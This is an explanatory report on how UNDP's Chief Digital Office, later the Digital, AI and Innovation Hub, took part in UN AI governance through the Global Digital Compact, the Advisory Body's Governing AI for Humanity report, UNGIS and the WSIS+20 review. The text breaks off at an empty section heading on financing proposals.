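# The UNDP Chief Digital Office in UN AI governance: the Global Digital Compact and the Summit of the Future

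## What the Chief Digital Office is and where it stands in the UN system

The Chief Digital Office leads work on digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI) at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's development agency. UNDP set it up in 2019 to help developing countries use digital technology and to modernise UNDP itself. Since 2025 the work has continued under a broader name, the Digital, AI and Innovation Hub. The office advises governments and runs projects with them, but does not regulate AI. It brings what it learns from this work into UN discussions of how countries should govern the technology.

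Two of those discussions ended in September 2024. One produced the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), an agreement on digital cooperation and AI. UN member states adopted it at the Summit of the Future in New York. The other discussion produced *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by the 39 experts of the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body).

A development agency takes part in AI governance because the means of building AI are so unevenly spread. Robert Opp, who heads the office, says in *AI for Development* that Africa has 2 percent of the world's data centres, that only 5 percent of African AI innovators have the computing power they need, and that many AI models work poorly or not at all in languages with 1.2 billion native speakers. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, Opp explains that the 5 percent figure comes from a question UNDP put to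 a group of innovators in the developing world, so it reflects how they rate their own access and is not a continent-wide survey.

Masango and Chan (2026), in *Global commitments, local action*, argue that global principles take effect only through national institutions, and that countries' experience should shape the global rules. An agency with staff in most capitals could pass knowledge between countries and the UN in both directions. Chengetai Masango runs the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy, and Yu Ping Chan works for UNDP's Hub, so both are also describing a role for their own organisations.

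### Mandate, founding and leadership

The General Assembly gave UNDP its mandate in 1965 as the central UN programme for development assistance. The mandate centres on poverty and inequality, and also covers governance, energy, the environment, crisis recovery and gender equality. UNDP works in more than 170 countries and territories through 135 country offices and sub-offices, with about 23,800 personnel, according to its *Analysis related to proposed UN80 initiative*, a paper on a possible merger with the UN's project-services agency UNOPS.

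UNDP receives none of the compulsory dues that member states pay to the UN. In 2024 it received $0.49 billion in voluntary contributions that it could spend as it saw fit, and $4.16 billion that donors had tied to particular purposes. Its digital work therefore depends a good deal on what individual donors want to fund. UNDP urges governments to spend more on digital skills and institutions in poor countries. This advice may be right, but UNDP has a financial interest in it because it asks governments to fund the kind of work UNDP does.

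UNDP ran digital projects long before it had a digital office. For example, it has supported Bangladesh's main e-government programme since 2007. UNDP's *WSIS+20 Reporting Template* (2024), which the Chief Digital Office filled in, dates both the office's founding and UNDP's first Digital Strategy to 2019. The UN Innovation Network's *UNDP Digital Strategy 2022-2025* dates the strategy's launch to 2018. The difference is small, since the strategy covered 2019 to 2021.

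Opp joined UNDP as its first Chief Digital Officer in late 2019, according to The Stack, a technology news site. He came from the World Food Programme, where he had directed innovation and set up ShareTheMeal, a smartphone app for small donations. He told The Innovator that requests from countries were ad hoc at first. UNDP says it then helped 82 countries adopt 580 digital solutions in response to the pandemic, including 149 systems for government services. Opp says that countries have since asked less often for single tools and more often how to build the underlying systems.

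UNDP adopted its second Digital Strategy in February 2022, to run until 2025. Under its "Digital by Default" policy, staff consider digital components whenever they plan a project. UNDP reported that over 70 percent of its projects had digital components in 2023, but it gives the share for 2025 only as more than half. These figures are a poor guide to the trend, and the definition of a digital component may have changed between the two counts.

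### What the office does for governments

UNDP lists five kinds of support from the office on its website: advice, access to vetted experts, partnerships, examples of good practice, and help expanding projects that work. Much of this support goes first to UNDP's country offices, which then work with their host governments. Opp divides the help that reaches governments into technology foundations, policies and strategies, and capacity building.

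The Digital Readiness Assessment is typical of this work. UNDP scores a country on connectivity, regulation, digital government, the economy and people, and the government uses the results to write a national strategy. Nearly 50 countries had been assessed by November 2024. UNDP credits the assessment with helping to create Mauritania's first government agency for digital transformation, though other causes may have mattered too. UNDP now offers similar national assessments for AI, along with AI support that includes help on strategies, training for civil servants and work on languages that have little digital text.

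*Capacity building*, a term that recurs throughout this work and in the UN agreements, means giving a country the skills, institutions, data, computing power and money to use and govern a technology. Because the term covers anything from a workshop to a national computing centre, capacity building is easy for governments to agree on but hard to measure. A small example is UNDP's Data to Policy training, which taught more than 250 policymakers from four countries in 2024 to use new sources of data in their decisions.

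*Digital public infrastructure* consists of shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange that public and private services run on. Opp compares it to roads and bridges. In India, for example, a company can connect its service to the Aadhaar digital identity system and the UPI payment system instead of building its own.

*Digital public goods* are open software, data, AI models, standards and content that others may reuse and that meet set conditions. Since 2021, UNDP has co-hosted the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes them. UNDP's own digital public goods include the National Carbon Registry, open-source software that any country can adapt to track the issue and trade of carbon credits. A government may build its digital public infrastructure with digital public goods or with commercial software.

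### From Chief Digital Office to Digital, AI and Innovation Hub

The Hub's name seems to have come into use in mid-2025. *Mr. Robert Opp*, a biography from May 2025 for the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), still has Opp leading the Chief Digital Office. On 27 June 2025, UNDP (2025) published its draft Strategic Plan for 2026 to 2029, which refers to "the new Digital, AI and Innovation Hub". The Hub combines digital programming with UNDP's work on innovation, data, AI analytics and what it calls systems thinking, which means treating connected problems together.

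The Hub is broader than the old office but appears to have grown out of it. UNDP's author page for Opp, *Robert Opp*, lists him as both Chief Digital Officer and Director of the Hub. The biography printed with The Innovator's interview matches the May 2025 one almost word for word, including the figure of more than 120 countries supported, but it names the Hub instead of the Chief Digital Office. Opp was still speaking publicly for UNDP on AI in September 2026, when he appeared in GZERO Media's *How AI could accelerate global development* (2026).

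The unit's place inside UNDP seems to have changed too. UNDP's website described the Chief Digital Office as part of the Executive Office, close to UNDP's top leadership. An undated UNDP job advertisement places the Hub in the Bureau for Policy and Programme Support, which supplies policy expertise to country offices. In November 2024 UNDP still named the office and the bureau separately. The move probably brings digital specialists closer to colleagues who work on poverty or climate but gives them less direct access to UNDP's leadership.

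UNDP's second Digital Strategy ended in 2025, and UNDP does not appear to have issued a third. The general Strategic Plan now covers the subject instead. It names digital and AI transformation as one of three "accelerators" of all UNDP's work, alongside gender equality and sustainable finance. AI is now more prominent in UNDP's main planning document, but the plan has only a few paragraphs on the subject, while the earlier strategies were entirely about it.

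### Who decides what at the UN

Member states negotiate and adopt UN texts. Agencies such as UNDP can submit proposals, offer expertise and carry out what governments have agreed, but they have no vote. Member states also oversee UNDP through its Executive Board, which took up the new Strategic Plan in August 2025.

Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a running record of the process, shows that the Compact was made according to this division. The Secretary-General proposed an agreement in 2021. The Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (the Tech Envoy's office) then collected views from governments, companies, civil society and others, and UNDP made a submission. The co-facilitators were two ambassadors, first those of Rwanda and Sweden and later those of Sweden and Zambia. They held discussions on eight topics, including AI, between March and June 2023, and published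 a first full text, the "zero draft", on 1 April 2024. Governments then negotiated from that draft. An agency had many chances to put an idea forward, but so did the other participants, so finding an agency's idea in the final text does not show that the agency persuaded governments to include it.

The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a General Assembly resolution. It commits governments politically but does not bind them legally as a treaty would. The Advisory Body's report carries even less formal weight, because the body's members were experts advising the Secretary-General and no government had to accept what they wrote.

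Several other UN bodies also work on digital technology and AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) handles telecommunications and technical standards. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, leads on ethics, and its member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The Tech Envoy's office supported the Compact process and the Advisory Body. That office's successor, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, coordinates digital policy across the UN and supports the Compact's follow-up.

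UNDP's distinctive asset among these bodies is its network of country offices. It often works with the others, including ITU on training and UNESCO on national AI assessments, but their roles are not clearly separated. *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, quotes the budget advisers who reviewed the plan for the successor office. They wanted a full map of the UN's existing coordination bodies to avoid duplication and, for the time being, opposed ten proposed new posts. The General Assembly's budget committee followed their guidance.

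An older coordination system was already in place under the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The name now also covers the UN process that follows up on the summit. WSIS led to the Internet Governance Forum, which the Secretary-General first convened in 2006 so that companies, engineers and civil society could discuss internet policy alongside governments. The General Assembly has since made the forum permanent. Within WSIS, UNDP helps lead the work on capacity building, on laws and policies that favour digital development, and on international cooperation.

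UN agencies coordinate their WSIS work through the UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS). While UNDP chaired the group in 2023 and 2024, UNGIS also coordinated its members' contributions to the discussions on the Compact.

### Timeline of the UN process

| Date | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Secretary-General | Issues the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation |
| 2021 | Secretary-General | Proposes a Global Digital Compact in the report *Our Common Agenda* |
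| 30 April 2023 | Tech Envoy's office | Closes the public consultation on the Compact |
| October 2023 | Secretary-General | Launches the Advisory Body |
| December 2023 | Advisory Body | Publishes its interim report |
| 1 April 2024 | Co-facilitators | Publish the zero draft of the Compact |
| 19 September 2024 | Advisory Body | Publishes its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* |
| 22 September 2024 | Member states | Adopt the Compact at the Summit of the Future |
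| 24 December 2024 | General Assembly | Turns the Tech Envoy's office into the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |

The order of these steps limits claims about influence. The Advisory Body's final report came out three days before governments adopted the Compact, too late to shape most of the bargaining. But its interim report came out more than three months before the zero draft, which already proposed an international scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue on AI governance.

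## What UNDP asked of the Global Digital Compact and what governments adopted

UNDP submitted its requests to the 2023 public consultation, nearly a year before the zero draft. Its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* contains about four pages of short proposals. They mostly concern skills, money and basic digital systems in poor countries, and AI comes up only three times.

### UNDP's requests

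UNDP called for "a massive upscaling of digital capacity building", from basic skills to policymaking. It argued that many governments want to digitise but lack the knowledge, staff and money. It particularly emphasised public officials, who have to judge new technologies and decide how to use them. In a statement in early 2024, UNDP said partner countries request capacity building more often than any other digital support.

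UNDP also proposed a "Global Digital Commons", a shared stock of technology that countries could reuse. It observed that governments were each building their own systems for identity, social protection and carbon trading. Working alone, they pay more, duplicate effort and risk depending on a single supplier they cannot easily leave. UNDP wanted the UN to promote digital public goods and "inclusive and rights-based" digital public infrastructure instead. UNDP linked this infrastructure to accountable institutions, rules on data, and ways for people to complain when a digital service fails them.

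UNDP also asked for help making room in low-income countries' budgets for digital identity, social protection, training and start-up capital. It wanted the Global South to have the capacity to help make global rules, since many countries struggle even to control digitalisation within their own borders. It asked companies to commit to social protection in the countries where they operate, respect for human rights and the environment, fair access to technology jobs, and products that do not deepen inequality.

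Only one of the three mentions of AI is a demand. UNDP wanted companies to make sure that their products, especially those based on AI, protect human rights and do not worsen inequality. It gave AI for local languages as an example of a problem that many countries share, and used "AI preparedness" to describe work it was already doing. UNDP did not propose the scientific panel, the global dialogue or the AI fund that later took up much of the Compact's AI section.

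Opp gave AI somewhat more weight later in 2023. In an interview with BMZ Digital.Global, a website on the German development ministry's digital work, he included the governance of very powerful AI among the issues the Compact should cover. He raised it last, after the fragmentation of the internet, privacy and human rights online. Opp worried that a few companies and countries held the most powerful systems. To counter this, he suggested strengthening local technology industries and promoting digital public goods. He also said human rights "should not be optional", and expected existing bodies such as ITU and the Human Rights Council to put the Compact into practice.

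### The route through UNGIS

UNDP also had access to the discussions through UNGIS. According to the group, UNDP shared its chair with ITU in 2023 and 2024. UNGIS took its positions collectively. For its 2023 contribution to the Compact, it gathered views at meetings during that year's WSIS Forum, an annual conference on digital development, and then drafted the text online with its members.

That contribution was mostly about institutions. UNGIS invited governments to use its network of more than 30 UN organisations. It also asked them to align the Compact with WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of WSIS due in 2025, so that two UN processes would not do the same work. UNDP spoke for the group at the Compact consultations in early 2024.

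UNGIS became more specific after seeing the zero draft. On 24 April 2024, it argued that WSIS had absorbed two decades of new technology, including e-commerce and cloud computing, and could do the same with AI (UNGIS, 2024). It also proposed that the Compact mention UNGIS by name. Its members had an interest in this, because the zero draft included a new digital coordination office in the UN Secretariat, and the agencies that ran the WSIS process stood to lose some of their role to it. Their worry that the office would duplicate existing work was still reasonable, and the UN's own budget advisers later raised it too.

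### The requests beside the adopted text

The table compares these requests with the adopted Compact. "Met" means that the agreed wording covers the request, whether or not anyone has carried it out.

| Part of the Compact | Request | What governments adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs 12–13, skills | Capacity building on a large scale | National skills strategies, targets for training public officials, and recognition that international finance must grow | Met |
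| Paragraphs 14–17, digital public goods and infrastructure | Reusable technology as a "Global Digital Commons" | Commitments to develop, share and fund digital public goods, without the "commons" label | Met |
| Paragraphs 14–17, digital public goods and infrastructure | Rights-based digital public infrastructure | Safeguards for "user-centred" infrastructure, with no mention of human rights in these paragraphs | Weakened |
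| Paragraphs 60–63, AI capacity | Local-language AI and AI preparedness, both mentioned in passing | Partnerships on training, data, computing power and local solutions | Met, and well beyond the request |
| Paragraph 67, finance | Room in low-income countries' budgets for digital investment | A general call for more digital aid and pooled funds, with no sums | Weakened |
| Paragraph 68, WSIS | Use of existing WSIS machinery (from UNGIS) | A promise to build on WSIS processes and forums | Met |
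| Paragraph 69, UN entities | UN support for countries | An invitation to UN bodies, including UNDP by name, to help within their existing mandates | Met |
| Paragraph 69, UN entities | A named role for UNGIS (from UNGIS) | No mention of UNGIS | Absent |
| AI and internet governance sections | Capacity for the Global South to take part in rule-making | Equal representation in AI governance as a principle, and voluntary funding for the Internet Governance Forum | Weakened |
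| Human rights section | Duties for companies | Calls on companies to respect human rights and assess their impact, with nothing on social protection | Weakened |

UNDP did well on general aims and less well on requests that would have required governments or companies to give something up. On finance, governments called for digital work to become an integral part of development aid and mentioned the digital stream of the Joint SDG Fund, a pooled fund for UN agencies that UNDP helps to run. This helps UNDP but does little for a finance ministry that cannot afford a digital identity system.

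On AI, governments agreed to far more than UNDP had requested, so the overlap is poor evidence that they were responding to its submission. In the zero draft and the first revision, the co-facilitators listed programmes of ITU, UNESCO and the World Health Organization as examples of UN work on AI capacity, but none of UNDP's. Later texts replaced the list with a general reference to existing UN mechanisms.

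### Digital public infrastructure from draft to draft

UNDP's strongest claim to have shaped the Compact concerns digital public infrastructure. India made the subject a priority in 2023, when it held the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. UNDP's *Twenty years in the implementation of outcomes of the World Summit* (2024) describes UNDP as India's official "knowledge partner" on the topic. UNDP produced two publications for the presidency and says they helped the G20's digital ministers agree that such infrastructure can speed up development.

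Opp describes UNDP's part more modestly in UNDP's *Putting People at the Heart of Technological Advancement* (2024), saying that UNDP "supported the process of defining" digital public infrastructure by consensus. India was probably the main force behind the agreement, because it held the chair and had well-known systems of its own to promote. UNDP plausibly contributed too, since ministers needed a description that fitted countries with very different systems.

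So several of the governments that would negotiate the zero draft had already accepted the idea by the time the co-facilitators wrote it. The zero draft, which Digital Watch reproduces in full, had a separate section on digital public goods and infrastructure. Under the draft, governments would share good practice, invest more and, by 2030, "develop and agree on" safeguards for safe, inclusive, secure and responsible infrastructure. They would also recognise the digital public goods standard, which the Digital Public Goods Alliance uses to decide what counts as a digital public good. UNDP co-hosts the Alliance.

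In the first revision, published in May 2024 and also available from Digital Watch, the co-facilitators removed the reference to the standard. They also changed the text so that governments would "decide on" the safeguards instead of agreeing on them. This may have been meant to protect each government's freedom to choose, but the drafts include no explanations. The co-facilitators also added AI models to the description of digital public goods and extended the promise of more investment in infrastructure to cover those goods.

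Revision 2, dated 26 June, replaced "responsible" infrastructure with "user-centred" infrastructure and let each country tailor the safeguards to its needs. The final text uses both adjectives. Paragraph 17(c) commits governments to develop and decide on safeguards that "can be implemented in different contexts". UNDP's submission had used "rights-based", but the term does not appear in this section of any of these texts.

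UNDP was meanwhile writing safeguards for digital public infrastructure (DPI) with the Tech Envoy's office. They released the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework in September 2024, the month governments adopted the Compact. UNDP describes the framework as practical guidelines, drawn up with many outside groups, for building safe and inclusive infrastructure in the public interest. Opp had said in June that it would consist of principles, practices and processes that put people's privacy and rights first.

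UNDP and the Tech Envoy's office can offer the framework to any government that wants it. Paragraph 17(c) covers the same subject, but it is a promise by governments to decide on safeguards by 2030. It does not mention the framework, so governments remain free to choose other safeguards. The framework also puts more emphasis on rights, at least as Opp describes it, while the paragraph lists only general qualities such as "safe" and "inclusive".

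The Tech Envoy's office supported the Compact process while working with UNDP on safeguards, so ideas could easily have passed from one project to the other, but no published document shows that they did.

### How far the match shows influence

Many others made the same requests as UNDP. The Permanent Mission of Bangladesh to the UN (2024) asked the co-facilitators to acknowledge the "critical need for capacity building in developing countries" and aligned itself with the statement of the G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries. UNDP and Bangladesh's government have long worked together, so they may have influenced each other's views, but it is just as likely that both were describing the same shortage of capacity.

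Support for WSIS was equally broad. Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024) lists Iran, Nigeria and Switzerland, as well as the G77 and China, among the governments asking for a clear reference to WSIS. APC, a civil society network that works on internet access and rights, wanted a stronger UNGIS to coordinate the follow-up to the Compact. The co-facilitators had already promised in the zero draft to build on WSIS. When UNGIS commented on that draft, it asked to be mentioned by name, but governments did not name it.

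Ideas that belonged mainly to UNDP are a better test, and few of them survived. The term "Global Digital Commons" disappeared, as did the digital public goods standard. The zero draft called for support for "national digital readiness assessments", a phrase close to the name of UNDP's Digital Readiness Assessment, but by the second revision this had become "national and regional assessments". The original wording may not have come from UNDP, since other organisations also carry out readiness studies.

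The co-facilitators had already named UNDP in the zero draft, together with ITU, UNESCO and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, so the mention of UNDP in paragraph 69 does not show that it bargained well. These four agencies organise the WSIS Forum, and the list probably reflects the roles they already had. The wording became weaker during the negotiations, with governments changing "request" the agencies' support in the zero draft to "invite" it in the final text.

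UNDP probably helped make digital public infrastructure familiar and acceptable to governments. The evidence for this is indirect, but stronger than the evidence that UNDP changed what governments agreed on finance or AI.

### Criticism of the final text

In July 2024 the co-facilitators put a third revision of the compact under a "silence procedure", which treats a text as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. Governments objected, according to Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024). The groups that signed the brief had followed the process for two years and complained that this revision, unlike earlier ones, had not been made public. Gaballa, writing for the Internet Society in *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact*, also says that governments finished the text with limited input from others.

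The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking the Global Digital Compact* (2026) argues that the wording grew vaguer with each revision so that more governments could accept it. The drafts largely support this. The zero draft set targets for 80 percent of people to have basic digital skills and for entry-level broadband to cost less than 2 percent of the average income of the poorest 40 percent. In the final text, the aims are basic skills "for as many as possible" and broadband at prices accessible to most people. Governments also dropped a target of increasing finance for development data by 50 percent, although they kept a similar target for the amount of data available.

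The zero draft would have had the Secretary-General propose a new advisory service under the UN human rights office, available "upon request". In the final text, governments only acknowledge the office's existing efforts and leave them to voluntary funding. The foundation objects that governments cut the service back by making it available only "upon request", but that condition was already in the zero draft. The foundation is still largely right about the effect, since the service gained no secure funding.

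Other changes strengthened the text. Governments added commitments on human rights due diligence, meaning checks for possible harm to people's rights, and on "effective oversight and remedy mechanisms". The change on internet shutdowns is harder to judge. Earlier drafts required any restriction to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. In the final text, governments promise to refrain from shutdowns. This wording drops the tests critics wanted, but also the suggestion that some restrictions are acceptable.

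The best defence of the vaguer text is that governments with very different political systems accepted it. This matters to UNDP because it works in countries with the consent of their governments. Its staff can point to a commitment the host government has made, even where a stricter agreement would have found no support. But the vagueness also makes it hard to show that a government has fallen short. That may be acceptable for skills and infrastructure, but it is less acceptable for human rights, where people most need protection from governments that would prefer loose wording.

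### What the WSIS+20 review decided

In the Compact, governments left open how the WSIS machinery would help to carry it out and invited the WSIS+20 review to work on the question. In July 2025, UNGIS again sought formal recognition in its response to an early outline of the review's outcome (UNGIS, 2025). CADE's *The United Nations Group on the Information Society urges stronger system-wide coordination* reports that UNGIS called its explicit inclusion in the final document essential. By then UNGIS had prepared a "matrix" that matched the Compact's commitments with existing UN activities, which the UN used to list its initiatives in the implementation map that governments had requested in the Compact.

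In its comments on the draft outcome, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies suggested replacing a paragraph on UNGIS's work with text encouraging each agency to add its own milestones up to 2027. The disagreement was partly about who would be responsible for the plan.

This time UNGIS got most of what it wanted. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), adopted on 17 December, governments called for the group's work to continue and grow stronger. They asked it to write a joint road map for carrying out the WSIS agreements and the Compact together. They also noted the new office's role, so the two bodies still share coordination.

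Several other decisions affect UNDP. UNDP and the other agencies that lead the WSIS "action lines", its main themes of work, must write road maps that link these themes to the Compact, with possible targets and indicators. An UNGIS task force will study how to improve finance for digital development. A separate UN working group on AI must map the UN's AI training and fill the gaps, including through a fellowship for government officials. The road maps and the finance study must use existing resources.

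Governments repeated that digital public infrastructure drives development and needs more investment. They also recognised "multiple models and definitions" of it, where the Compact had referred only to multiple models. Governments evidently still had no single agreed definition, even though UNDP had helped the G20 reach one in 2023. However, the document connects digital systems with human rights more directly than the Compact's paragraphs on infrastructure do.

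Global Partners Digital (2025), a group that works on digital policy and human rights, concluded that the outcome clarified the roles of UN institutions but still had to be shown to work in practice. UNGIS presented its road map on 21 April 2026 to the UN commission that reviews progress on WSIS. UNDP was by then one of UNGIS's four vice-chairs, but ITU, UNESCO and the UN's regional commission for Western Asia led the initial work on the road map, according to a summary of an earlier meeting (UNGIS, 2026). Governments will review progress on the Compact at a high-level meeting of the General Assembly in 2027.

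## UNDP's place in Governing AI for Humanity and what followed the report

The Advisory Body worked during the same months as the Compact's negotiators. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. One of them was Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, whose office also housed the group's small secretariat. The published list of members omits their employers, so it does not show whether any had ties to UNDP. Any who did would not have been representing UNDP.

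### How the Advisory Body gathered its evidence

The members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote an interim report in under two months and spent much of the first half of 2024 consulting on it. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), draws on 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 participants, in which experts discussed single topics such as health or agriculture. The members also received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals, and surveyed experts on AI's risks and opportunities. The final report represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

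UNDP had at least two ways to contribute to the Advisory Body's work. In February 2024 the UN Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of UN organisations, asked 57 UN entities about their documents on AI governance. UNDP was among the 44 that replied, and the Advisory Body drew on the results. On 11 March the Advisory Body consulted the UN's High-level Committee on Programmes, where agencies coordinate policy. UNDP may also have sent a written submission; the Advisory Body counted these but did not list their authors.

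The members thanked UN agency representatives for their frank assessments of what the UN can and cannot do, but did not name the agencies. UNDP therefore had chances to describe its work, but the record does not connect UNDP to any particular recommendation.

### The diagnosis and the seven recommendations

The members found gaps in representation, coordination and implementation in international AI governance. To measure representation, they examined seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration from the UK's 2023 AI safety summit. They found that 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, had joined none of them.

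The seven countries that had joined all of them were the G7 members, the only countries that could have, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers. The figure of 118 is more informative, though it excludes regional agreements and UN texts such as UNESCO's Recommendation. Those 118 countries had taken part in some discussions of AI, but not in the ones where the richest countries were setting out their approach.

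| Recommendation | What it would do | UNDP's part |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Report each year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks | Not named; ITU and UNESCO would help support the panel |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year to compare rules and share serious incidents | One of several agencies that could contribute |
| AI standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and technical standards | Not named; ITU would help lead |
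| Capacity development network | Link training centres and share computing power and data | An example of an agency with existing training programmes |
| Global fund for AI | Pay for computing, data and tools where countries lack them | Mentioned as a recipient of Joint SDG Fund money |
| Global AI data framework | Agree principles and model contracts for AI training data | Not named; the UN's trade law commission could start the process |
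| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six proposals and advise the Secretary-General | One of six UN bodies that might lend staff |

The Advisory Body had also considered a new international agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules. It decided not to recommend one for now, partly because governments showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. That choice left most of the practical work to existing agencies, including UNDP.

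### Where UNDP appears in the report

*Governing AI for Humanity* mentions UNDP mostly in footnotes. For the policy dialogue, the Advisory Body suggested that UNDP, ITU, UNCTAD and the UN's Development Coordination Office could speak about AI applications for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 goals for 2030. It listed UNDP alone for "support to national capacity for development". This task is close to how UNDP describes its own role and is the most distinctive one the report gives it.

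UNDP also appears in a chart of UN documents on AI governance because it and the Digital Public Goods Alliance developed the digital public goods standard for AI systems. The Advisory Body counted this work as part of the UN's contribution to AI governance but made no recommendation about it.

The Advisory Body gave other agencies more central roles than UNDP. To speed up the UN's work, it proposed a steering committee led by the new AI office, ITU, UNCTAD and UNESCO, and did not name the other UN entities. It recommended UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology to countries that want to find gaps in their AI capacity, although UNDP had launched its own AI Landscape Assessment (AILA) in 2023. The members evidently saw UNDP as useful for carrying out national projects, but relied more on other agencies to design and run the global system.

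### What the network and the fund would supply

The capacity development network and the global fund are the proposals closest to UNDP's work. The network would link UN-affiliated training centres, ideally with at least one or two in each region. It would teach public officials how to govern AI. Researchers and social entrepreneurs working on local problems would get trainers, data, time on shared computers, and "sandboxes", which are controlled settings for testing a system before release. The network would also offer online courses, and fellowships at universities and technology companies.

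The centres would divide the work. One might run a computing cluster while another led training, and the AI office would help find computing time across the network. The members hoped to use idle machines, but acknowledged that different types of hardware do not work together easily and that urgent jobs, such as weather forecasts, must keep priority.

The fund would finance the network and help developers in countries that have too little computing power and cannot buy more. It would pay for shared computing, testing tools, data sets, and a store of reusable models. Companies could contribute computing time or training instead of cash. Governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies would have seats on its board.

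The members deliberately set a modest aim, to "put a floor under the AI divide", and did not promise computing that even rich countries struggle to get. Their examples are small and medium-sized models, such as one for training farmers in their own language, and existing open models that developers could adapt with local data. Users would pay reasonable fees towards running costs.

The Advisory Body estimated that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services, which it said was less than 1 percent of private investment in AI in 2023. It called the estimate indicative and gave no breakdown. The report mentions a company in the global South that spent $70 million on a three-month training run for a large language model. One such run would use 7 to 20 percent of the fund's yearly total, which explains why the members concentrated on smaller models.

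### What the Joint SDG Fund figures count

To show that a new fund was necessary, the Advisory Body examined existing ones, including the Joint SDG Fund. It reported that the Fund's digital stream had funded only one project, worth $250,000. Two months later, however, UNDP reported 22 approved programmes with a total budget of $66.5 million.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Money for one digital project by the end of 2023, half to ITU and half to UNDP |
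| 2.27 percent | The digital stream's delivery rate at the end of 2023 |
| $38.6 million | Money the Fund allocated to its digital round during 2024 |
| $40.3 million | The Fund's share of the budgets for the 22 programmes, as UNDP reported it in November 2024 |
| $26.1 million | Money from other sources for the same programmes |
| $66.5 million | The programmes' total budget, after rounding |

A delivery rate is normally spending as a share of the money received, so a rate of 2.27 percent on $250,000 would mean about $5,700 spent. The UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2024) records a payment of $125,000 to ITU in 2023, which fits ITU's half of the project.

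Timing explains most of the gap. According to the Joint SDG Fund's *Trailblazing Change* (2024), the terms for its main new funding rounds were approved in February 2024. The Advisory Body published its report in September 2024 but used figures from the end of 2023, before the new digital round had begun. The Fund then grew quickly, and in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), digital transformation is the largest of five funding rounds, with well over two fifths of the money. The small difference between the annual report's $38.6 million and UNDP's $40.3 million may come from different dates or accounting rules.

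UNDP's larger figures are for approved budgets, not money spent or results achieved, and they do not separate AI from other digital work. The projects in the Joint SDG Fund's *SDG Transitions* include a mobile platform with real-time data for farmers in Kenya and better-connected digital services in Guatemala. These projects may be valuable, and some may use AI, but few governments would regard them as a substitute for computing power or AI training data.

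The Advisory Body's case for a separate fund therefore depends more on the Joint SDG Fund's rules than on the $250,000. The Fund pays UN entities and does not directly fund governments or communities. It also doesn't fund cross-border projects, which would rule out a computing centre shared by several countries. Companies had given it only $83,155 since 2017. Even the $38.6 million for all digital work in 2024 was about a ninth of the lowest estimate of the annual funding needed for AI capacity.

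UNDP has a stake in this choice. Through a joint facility with ITU, it leads the group that gives technical support to the digital round. It also sits on the committee that oversees the Joint SDG Fund's operations, and it can receive money for projects. Expanding the Fund would probably strengthen UNDP's role, while a new AI fund could pay governments and local institutions directly.

### How the ideas reached the Compact's negotiators

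In paragraph 63 of the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways to finance AI capacity building that "take into account" the Advisory Body's recommendations on a global fund. The Advisory Body's final report had come out only three days earlier, so governments almost certainly knew about the proposal before the report was published.

Members of the Advisory Body presented the interim report to member states on 12 January 2024 and updated them on 25 March and 22 April. Staff of the Tech Envoy's office could also follow the body's discussions while helping with the Compact.

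The interim report is the most likely source for the scientific panel in the zero draft. Its list of possible international functions began with scanning for new developments and building scientific consensus. The list also included international collaboration on data, computing power and talent, the three things that the network and the fund were later meant to supply.

The data framework seems to have come later. Commenters complained that the interim report said too little about how companies obtain and use training data, and the members responded with a separate recommendation. The *Governing AI for Humanity* slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI compare the report with the adopted Compact. For the Compact, they list calls for cooperation on data sets and other references to data governance, but no equivalent framework. Governments may also have found the subject harder to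 agree on.

None of this points to UNDP as a source, and its known contacts with the Advisory Body did not concern these proposals in particular.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In paragraph 56 of the Compact, governments committed to setting up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In paragraph 57, they left the detailed terms to further negotiation among member states.

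The General Assembly settled those terms in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, within the range of 30 to 50 that the Advisory Body had suggested. They serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly summary of the evidence. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. It scheduled the first Global Dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva and the second for 2027 in New York. The Advisory Body had wanted the dialogue held twice as often.

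UN system employees cannot join the panel, so UNDP has no seat on it. UNDP can still give the experts evidence about how AI is used in poorer countries, where researchers often have little data. At the Dialogue, it can share lessons from national projects, much as the Advisory Body suggested, but governments decide what to do with them.

### The Secretary-General's financing proposals

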